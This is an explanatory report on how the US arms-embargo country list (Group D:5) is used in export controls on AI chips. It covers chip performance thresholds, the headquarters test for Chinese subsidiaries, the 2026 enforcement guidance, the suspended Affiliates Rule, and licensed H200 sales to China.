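# Arms-embargoed countries and the limits of export controls on AI chips

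## Arms embargo lists and export controls on AI chips

Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a United States arms embargo. It has 21 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces those rules. Since November 2023, BIS has also used the list to control exports of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and servers that contain them. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

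Arms embargoes and chip controls developed separately. An arms embargo is usually a response to a war, a coup or a massacre, and it covers goods that only armed forces and police want. AI chips are commercial products that cloud companies buy by the tens of thousands. BIS wrote its chip rules with China in mind, and most of the evidence on how they work comes from China. But the rules apply to a whole list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes 20 besides China.

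### How a country joins the list

The State Department licenses American weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Section 126.1 (22 CFR 126.1) lists the countries for which the department's policy is to deny licenses. The policy also covers services such as training and repair, and Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* notes that it applies to imports from those countries as well as exports to them.

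A country can be listed in section 126.1 because of United Nations Security Council sanctions or a finding about terrorism, among other grounds, according to the text FindLaw reproduces. In July 2025 the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* amendments revised the entries for Haiti, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic to follow recent Security Council resolutions. China's entry instead stems from the United States' suspension of arms exports after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Congress put the suspension into law the following year.

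Embargoes also differ in breadth. The department refuses nearly all exports to some countries, but only exports to certain buyers in others. The Ethiopian embargo, imposed in November 2021 during the war in Tigray, was of the narrower kind and applied to military, security and intelligence bodies, according to *State Department Terminates ITAR Arms Embargo on Ethiopia* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

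The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies the State Department's list of arms-embargoed countries into its own regulations. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups. Group D is a table of countries of concern, with columns for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargo (D:5). A country can have marks in several columns. A note under the table provides that State's list controls if the BIS copy differs from it.

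Cambodia's case shows the practical effect of that note. The State Department removed Cambodia from section 126.1 on November 7, 2025, citing the country's pursuit of peace and security and its renewed defense cooperation with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not delete Cambodia's Group D:5 mark from its own table until February 2026. BIS explained in *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) that the leftover mark had no effect in the interval, because Cambodia had left Group D:5 on the day State acted.

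Two more countries came off the list in 2026. In September, State published a final rule removing Ethiopia, according to allAfrica's *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026). Syria followed on October 1, weeks after the Secretary of State rescinded its designation as a state sponsor of terrorism, according to Naharnet's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026). These changes leave the following members, grouped by the other EAR restrictions they face.

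| Position in the EAR | Members of Country Group D:5 |
|---|---|
| Broad trade sanctions under Part 746 as well | Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia |
| Marks in other columns of Group D | Afghanistan, Burma, China, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Arms embargo the only mark in Group D | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Zimbabwe |

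Cyprus still has an entry in section 126.1, but State has been suspending its embargoed status a year at a time. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) extended the suspension to September 30, 2026. BIS's table has no embargo mark for Cyprus, so the country's status depends on State's renewals. Secondary lists quickly go out of date, so exporters have to read State's current text. Caltech's list, for example, still shows Cambodia, Cyprus, Ethiopia and Syria, and it includes Kyrgyzstan, which BIS places in Group D for reasons other than an arms embargo.

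The chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5" because BIS treats Macau, a special administrative region of China with its own customs regime, as a separate destination. Macau has its own row in Group D, without an embargo mark, and the State Department does not list it, so a rule that mentioned only D:5 would not cover it. BIS added Macau to the chip controls by name in January 2023, citing the risk that goods sent there would move on to the mainland. Hong Kong was also treated as a separate destination until 2020, when the United States stopped recognizing its autonomy for trade purposes. For export control purposes, "China" now includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

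### From weapons parts to processors

Before 2023, Group D:5 had a modest role. Over the previous decade, the government had moved many less sensitive military items, such as parts for aircraft and vehicles, from State's control to Commerce's, where they became the "600 series". Commerce used Group D:5 to keep those parts from reaching countries to which State would not sell the whole weapon. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2019), Venezuela's membership restricted the use of licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying) for 600 series and certain space-related items, and brought a stricter review of applications. Because these controls all concerned military goods, a list of arms embargoes was the natural one to use.

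The chip controls of October 7, 2022 applied to China and did not use the arms embargo list. BIS added entries to its control list for advanced chips (3A090) and computers containing them (4A090), and required a licence to send either to China. The rule also restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers and for factories making the most advanced chips.

A year later, in its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the licence requirement for chips to every country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of countries the United States trusts more. The requirement then covered Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, for instance, but not Israel, which is in both Group D and A:6. In the rules on supercomputers and advanced chip factories, the agency replaced "China and Macau" with "Macau and Group D:5".

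The arms-embargo list, D:5, is one of three lists that determine where a chip needs a licence, but BIS treats applications for D:5 countries more strictly. Under the 2023 rule, BIS would presume approval for an application to ship to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, and presume denial for one to ship to Macau or a D:5 country. It would also presume denial for a buyer located anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. As of June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, requires licences for high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and a range of chipmaking tools only when they go to Macau or a D:5 country.

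BIS appeared to stop relying on country lists in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five countries that belong to none of those groups.

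### Destination, end user and end use

Export controls can apply to a place, a customer or an activity, and the rules on AI chips use all three.

If a distributor ships a pallet of AI chips to Shanghai, a destination control applies because China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The control applies whether the buyer is a university, a game studio or the army.

If a shipment of AI chips goes to a Malaysian company whose parent is in Shanghai, the chips never enter an embargoed country, but an end-user control still applies to the sale because of who the buyer is. One such control is the headquarters test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in November 2023, according to its May 2026 guidance (BIS, 2026). Another is the Entity List, which names specific foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply.

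An end-use control restricts chips according to how they will be used. BIS has had such controls on supercomputers and advanced chip factories since 2022, and the November 2026 rule added one for data centers that provide more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies from listed countries. These controls depend on what the seller knows or should have worked out from warning signs. They are by far the hardest of the three for exporters to apply, because exporters can check an address more easily than they can check how the chips will be used.

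### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip that travels from Taiwan to a server factory in Malaysia and then to a customer in Dubai may never enter the United States. BIS asserts authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made item as subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip design software and factory tools from American companies are so widely used that almost any advanced chip falls under the rule.

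The version for AI chips has two parts. The first covers the product, roughly chips and computers that meet the performance thresholds and derive from American technology. The second covers the destination, which was China in 2022 and which the 2023 rule expanded to match the new country groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *AI Diffusion Rule* removed the geographical limit, so knowing that a chip is going anywhere in the world is enough. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the rest.

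A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. The foreign direct product rule only gives BIS jurisdiction over the chip. Whether a particular shipment needs a licence depends on the controls that apply to its destination, user and use.

The rule also covers exports from China. A Chinese company might design a powerful AI chip with American software and send the design to a foundry abroad. Section 742.6 requires that company to get an American licence to export the production technology, unless the destination is one of the trusted countries in A:5 or A:6. Taiwan is in A:6, so this particular requirement does not cover a design sent to a foundry there.

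### Measuring a chip

BIS needed a definition of controlled chips that would still apply if product names changed. Its first definition, in 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips for the Chinese market with slower connections but similar computing power. In its 2023 rule, BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and defined two measures.

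Total processing performance (TPP) captures raw power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different modes on one scale, since a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations in a second as 16-bit ones. Each multiply-and-add calculation counts as two operations. A chip's TPP is the highest result across its modes. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros, but the regulation uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

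Performance density divides that score by size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The area used to calculate density covers the parts of the chip made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added density because a limit on processing power alone would let buyers order many small, efficient chips, each under the limit, and wire them together. Entry 3A090 combines the two measures.

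| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The entry covers any chip that meets the criteria in at least one row. It excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, so most gaming cards are exempt.

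Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2023. The server version performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, half the sparse figure of 3,958 trillion that Nvidia advertises. Multiplying the dense figure by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit mode gives the same result because it runs at half the speed with numbers twice as long. The TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the H100 falls under 3A090.a regardless of its size. Its density of about 19.4 (15,800 divided by 814 square millimeters) would also put it there. A server built around H100s falls under 4A090, the companion entry for computers.

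The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, fell outside 3A090 altogether. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the third row. It has the same area as the H100, so its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the fourth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence for the chip anyway. Precise thresholds make it easy for a company to tell whether a chip is controlled, and just as easy to design one that falls slightly below them.

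### What a licence requirement does

These rules require exporters to apply for a licence but do not ban exports outright, and the outcome depends on the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to the request. A presumption of denial is close to a ban in practice, though an applicant can try to overcome it. Case-by-case review leaves the result open. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections to the 2023 rules, BIS specified that even D:5 buyers could get case-by-case review for less sensitive chips, a category that excluded data-center chips meeting 3A090.a. Some products could be shipped without a licence if the exporter first notified BIS, which would either confirm within 25 days that the shipment could proceed or require an application.

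The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its license review policy without changing the list or the thresholds. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, but only for China and Macau. The rule did not extend this change to Haiti or Zimbabwe, even though China is the principal target of the chip controls.

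Other D:5 countries face much broader controls under Part 746 of the EAR, which contains the embargoes and broad sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Part 746 controls on Cuba cover everything on its control list and most goods that are not on it, with a general policy of denial. Iran is also under comprehensive controls, and the Treasury Department runs its own embargoes on both countries. The 2024 corrections list Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria as countries for which Part 746 rules out the notification route. D:5 adds little to the rules on direct shipments to these countries, since an exporter must already consult Part 746 before sending even an ordinary laptop to Havana. Syria's removal from the arms list does not by itself lift the Part 746 sanctions.

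### The reasons BIS gives, and whether the list fits them

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly because AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all three. BIS also said that China seeks these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau's November 2026 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, aims not only to protect national security but also to have the rest of the world adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

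The military competition argument is about China, though parts of it also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It has very little to do with Eritrea or the Central African Republic, yet for the eight countries in the last row of the membership table, the arms embargo is the only mark in Group D that brings chips under control. Several of those embargoes rest on Security Council measures against armed groups. For example, the UN embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo has targeted non-governmental forces since 2008. State can write such distinctions into individual entries in section 126.1, but BIS's table marks only the country, so a hospital in Kinshasa that wants a server with AI chips faces the same presumption of denial as a militia would.

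In BIS's defense, the list already existed, nobody disputes its legal basis, and extending the controls beyond China removes some obvious places to set up a shell company. The extension has probably done little harm so far, since few people are trying to build large data centers in Somalia. The list's poor fit is clearer from the countries it omits. Arms embargoes are no guide to where smugglers route chips. The United States is willing to sell weapons to all five countries that BIS added by name in November 2026 because of diversion risk (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand).

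Because State's list governs, a diplomatic decision about weapons automatically changes how chips are treated, whether or not anyone at Commerce has considered computing. Cambodia no longer belongs to the group for which BIS presumes it will deny licences, and Cambodian companies operating abroad no longer fall under the headquarters test. State's published reasons for the change were peace, defense cooperation and the fight against transnational crime. BIS does keep some independent controls. Cambodia remains in Group D:1, so chips sent there are still subject to a licence requirement, and the separate restrictions on Cambodian military users stayed in place.

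## The headquarters rule for subsidiaries outside embargoed countries

The chip controls of October 2022 covered exports to China, but many Chinese companies also operate abroad. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Chinese firms could still obtain restricted technology through foreign subsidiaries and partners. A cloud company in Shenzhen could have its Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips and run them in a data center near Kuala Lumpur without anyone needing a licence.

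On November 17, 2023, BIS began requiring a licence under section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR to send AI chips to any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. This applied wherever the company receiving the chips was located. The rule mattered most in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Japan, where other buyers could get AI chips without a licence. In Vietnam, exports to any buyer already needed a licence, but a Chinese parent changed the likely decision from approval to denial.

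The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, which is often not where it is incorporated. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou. A test based on incorporation would miss it and many other large Chinese technology companies.

The requirement applies to every country on the arms-embargo list, so the South African subsidiary of a Zimbabwean telecoms company would need a licence. The disputes over the test have all been about Chinese companies.

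### The move to section 742.6

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence worldwide for the most powerful chips (3A090.a) and the computers that contain them (4A090.a), which made a special requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant for those items. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the rule moved the requirement for the ".a" items from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. The move did not affect the weaker ".b" chips.

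Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not change the text of the regulations. Hawkins reported in Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that it was widely understood that BIS would still require licences for the 45 countries it had covered since 2023. BIS did not say whether it would require them for any customers elsewhere.

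An exporter with a Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia could read this in two ways. On one reading, the headquarters requirement had lapsed for the best chips, because BIS had folded it into the worldwide requirement and then stopped enforcing that requirement in places like Malaysia. On the other, BIS had given up only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, so the headquarters requirement, which was more than a year older than that rule, still applied.

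Both readings have awkward consequences. If the requirement had lapsed, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought Nvidia's most powerful chips without a license but not weaker ones, which BIS is unlikely to have intended. If the requirement had survived, exporters were supposed to know that BIS was enforcing one paragraph of section 742.6 against some customers in Malaysia and ignoring it for others. The law firm Crowell & Moring traces the industry's confusion to the question of whether BIS had also suspended the older controls.

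Nvidia had less room for doubt. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the Commerce Department had sent Nvidia a letter directly imposing a licence requirement. Hawkins reports that AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips, is also subject to company-specific controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The uncertainty therefore mainly concerned the companies that assemble Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, the form in which most customers buy them.

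### The guidance of May 31, 2026

An anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, and titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington. It argued that BIS's decisions a year earlier had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced AI chips outside China. BIS posted its guidance two days later, on May 31.

In the guidance, BIS wrote that it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for ".a" items, and that "the answer is yes." BIS explained that because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy of non-enforcement applied only to customers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Exporters could still ship to those customers in Malaysia without a licence, but had to apply for one to sell to a Chinese subsidiary there, unless a licence exception was available.

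BIS followed up on June 17 with a single question and answer, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). The answer confirmed that the guidance covers servers and other products containing ".a" chips as well as the chips themselves.

The guidance also allows "bona fide operators" of data centers that already have the chips to not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice," provided their activities otherwise comply with the EAR. This allowance matters because the EAR's General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, the law firm Hogan Lovells interprets the allowance as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

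The allowance does not protect the companies that sold the chips. BIS referred exporters to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which companies use to report their own possible violations, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty. The allowance also does not let a data center buy more chips, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. Even so, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, objects in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that it lets Chinese firms keep chips they should never have had, and he wants the Commerce Department to start taking away their access.

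### Whether there was a gap, and whether anyone used it

BIS denies there was ever a gap. One of its officials told Hawkins that shipping AI chips to a Chinese firm without a licence was illegal even before May 31. But some Trump officials and export control practitioners said privately that no licence had been required until then. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, also says Chinese subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence during that year.

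BIS has the stronger argument on the text of the regulation, because section 742.6 still required a licence for every foreign destination, and declining to enforce a rule does not repeal it. Its position is weaker on fair notice. BIS took a year to say publicly which customers its non-enforcement policy did not cover, and an exporter facing a penalty could argue that the May 2025 announcement was misleading.

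That defense would be much stronger if BIS had ever told a company in writing that it needed no licence. The anonymous paper claimed that BIS had done so in an advisory opinion in the spring of 2026, but gave no evidence. The BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether any other written communication had confirmed the loophole, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS in a July 17 letter to hand over any such letters or opinions by August 7 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

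The evidence of actual sales is thin. Freifeld and Potkin quote an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips from one unnamed person in the chip industry. Even 200,000 chips would be about 6% of the 3.6 million Blackwell processors that Nvidia shipped in less than a year, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. But there is no way to check the estimate, and nobody has explained how the source arrived at it. McGuire thought Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale," but gave no figure.

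FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. The region was also having a data center boom, which would have increased orders anyway. FDD treats the allowance for existing data centers as a sign that illicit sales took place, but BIS could have included it as a precaution without knowing of any. FDD also cites procurement documents showing that the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips, which are evidence of demand but do not show that the chips came through foreign subsidiaries.

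However, some firms applied for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought the requirement had lapsed. Nvidia told Hawkins that its partners had consistently acted as though there was no loophole, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Neither the Reuters nor the Bloomberg report identifies a particular shipment. Large sales during the year were possible, but the public evidence does not establish that they happened.

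### Two customers in Malaysia

Suppose that in June 2026, just after the guidance, a Taiwanese server maker has two possible customers in Malaysia. Both want servers with Blackwell chips.

The first is a local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. Its only direct shareholder is a holding company in Singapore. A Hong Kong company owns that holding company, and the Hong Kong company's parent has its head office in Shenzhen. The server maker has to trace the ownership to the ultimate parent. Because that parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, the server maker needs a licence, even though the subsidiary has Malaysian directors and the servers will stay in Malaysia. BIS will presume that it should deny the application.

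The second customer is a data center company that a Malaysian family founded and runs from Kuala Lumpur. The family owns 75% and a Chinese investor owns 25%. The company is headquartered in Malaysia and has no parent in China, so the headquarters test does not require a licence.

If the Chinese investor held 80% of the shares and controlled the board, it would be the server maker's parent, and the server maker would need a licence. If the investor held 50%, or held 40% and could appoint most of the directors, it would be much less clear whether the server maker needed a licence, because the May guidance does not set a percentage or define "ultimate parent."

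The server maker also has to consider who will end up with the chips. Under the guidance, the requirement applies to items "for" a company whose headquarters or parent is in a D:5 country. If the Malaysian family is buying the servers on behalf of its Chinese investor, the family's 75% stake is unlikely to exempt the sale.

Since November 19, 2026, the second customer has also needed a licence, because BIS now requires one for most buyers in Malaysia, whoever owns them. The headquarters test still determines whether each of two similar companies in Japan or Germany needs a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, restates the test as existing law.

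### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has also tried a test based on ownership percentages. Historically, Entity List restrictions did not extend to companies that the listed parties owned, as the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary under a different name and address, and exporters could supply it until BIS listed it too.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS modeled it on a rule that the Treasury Department has long used for financial sanctions. The Affiliates Rule covered owners on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, a list of foreign military buyers, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Ownership could be direct or indirect, and exporters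 had to add together the stakes of all listed owners, so the restrictions applied to a business owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025. The suspension was part of a trade agreement with China but applied to affiliates everywhere. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned companies that the rule would return automatically after a year unless BIS acted, and advised them to use the time to fill gaps in what they knew about who owned their customers.

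A few days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is not in effect, but it will return after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

The two-month extension was also part of the trade truce, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes it. China's Ministry of Commerce made a matching move, suspending export controls on 16 American entities for another two months from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the ownership test applies next year may therefore depend more on trade talks than on how well the test works.

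The two tests can give different results for the same buyer. The table assumes the buyer is in a country such as Japan, where the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for AI chips.

| Who owns the buyer | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company on no list owns 100% | Licence needed | No effect |
| A Turkish company on the Entity List owns 100% | No effect | Licence needed |
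| Two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20%; a local family owns 50% | Probably no effect | Licence needed |
| A Chinese company on no list owns 25%; a local family owns 75% | No effect | No effect |

The headquarters test covers only AI chips, but it applies to every company from a listed country, including those BIS has never investigated. The Affiliates Rule would apply only to companies connected to a named party, but would cover whatever goods that party's listing covers, which is often everything subject to the EAR.

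The suspension therefore matters less for AI chips than for goods that the headquarters test does not cover. A wholly owned foreign subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still needs a licence for the chips because its parent is headquartered in China. The suspension leaves a gap mainly for joint ventures in which listed Chinese companies hold about half the shares, and for subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the D:5 countries. Warren complained in a July 30 release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that, without the suspended rule, listed companies can evade the controls by owning parts of other companies.

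### What the tests miss

A nominee owner holds shares in their own name for somebody else. If a businessman in Singapore secretly holds a company for a Chinese buyer, the company registry will show a Singaporean owner. The seller would still need a licence if the chips were really for the Chinese buyer, but a seller who trusts the registry will not know to apply. The Affiliates Rule would have the same problem, because it adds up the percentages held by listed owners, who may not be the real ones. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to identify the people who ultimately benefit from a customer's ownership, but where registries are secret, exporters may have to rely on what the customer tells them.

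A front company does not need to be owned by the company it buys for. Huawei, the Chinese technology company on the Entity List, used two little-known Chinese chip design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain parts for its AI processors from TSMC, according to Rhodium Group. Potentially millions of chips were involved, according to Warren's July 17 letter. Checking where these firms had their headquarters would have shown that they were Chinese, but not that they were ordering for Huawei. A 50% ownership test would not have shown that either, unless Huawei held at least half of their shares.

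In January 2025, BIS responded to the Huawei case with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule required chip factories to presume that advanced chips needed an export licence unless the factory had carried out certain checks on the customer. Warren argues that this rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, and so lost its force when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, made the same argument to Hawkins. BIS denied that this second gap existed, and its May 31 guidance did not mention it.

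A company can also move its headquarters. Suppose the founders of a Shenzhen AI company set up a new parent company in Singapore and move there with its senior managers, while most of its engineers stay in China. If the Singapore office really runs the business, the company may no longer meet the test, even though its owners, staff and customers are the same. The company is still Chinese under the rule if the office is only a mailing address. An exporter has to judge from the outside which is the case. The move would not affect whether the Affiliates Rule applied, but that rule would cover the company only if the founders or another owner with a large enough stake were on one of the lists.

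An investor can control a company without owning most of it. One with 20% of the shares may be able to direct the company because it is also the main lender and largest customer. The Affiliates Rule would miss this investor even if it were on the Entity List, and the headquarters test would probably miss it too. Conversely, a business would fall under the Affiliates Rule if a company on the Entity List held 50% of its shares, even if that company had no say in management and might have no way to obtain the chips. In its November 2026 rule, BIS told data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. These checks should alert sellers to more minority investors, although finding one does not by itself mean that the seller needs a licence.

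## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China

In 2026 BIS approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, despite the arms embargo on China. The policy it used was written around one product, Nvidia's H200. China then limited how many its companies could take, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

Nvidia's weaker H20 had gone through a similar reversal a year earlier. When the government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The White House relented in July, and in August The New York Times (2025) reported that the government would take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China. On December 8, President Trump announced a similar but larger deal that would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China and AMD sell its MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.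 The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this policy into the EAR on January 15, 2026. An application can get case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which a processor exchanges data with its memory chips. When a finished model is answering users, a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

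| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | under 21,000 | under 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The chip figures are based on the makers' specifications. The MI325X is within 1% of the TPP limit, so BIS presumably chose that limit to fit it. Blackwell chips are well over both limits.

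The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny an application to send an H200 to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Hangzhou than in Kuala Lumpur. That is a strange result for a control meant to keep computing power out of embargoed countries, although the government can more easily test and tax chips that pass through the United States.

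The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the American market. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and so could not be exported under this cap.

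Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no company on the Entity List is taking part in the sale or will get remote access. The final recipient must describe how it screens its customers and guards its premises. If it rents out computing, the exporter must also give BIS a list of its remote customers from Macau and seven D:5 countries (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela). The list need not include customers from other D:5 countries, such as Burma. Companies that rent out the chips cannot share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on them with users they have not disclosed to BIS.

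Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample that the laboratory selects, and confirm that they are no more powerful than the application stated. This would catch a Blackwell chip labelled as an H200. The test does not show who will use the chips in China. For that, BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter, which has an interest in making the sale.

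### How the government collects 25%

The rule does not mention a payment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the government collects the 25% through a tariff, introduced alongside the rule, on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. An H200 made in Taiwan enters the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory does its tests, and then leaves for China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), this detour was meant to let the government collect the money. The government probably taxes the chips on their way in because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

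### Approvals and deliveries

By May 2026, US officials had cleared about 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, for up to 75,000 chips each. But Particle News reported that no chips had shipped, because Chinese authorities had signalled that companies should pause their purchases. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Customers based in China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

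In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but BIS counts it as China. A data center in Malaysia would not, because BIS would still presume denial of a license.

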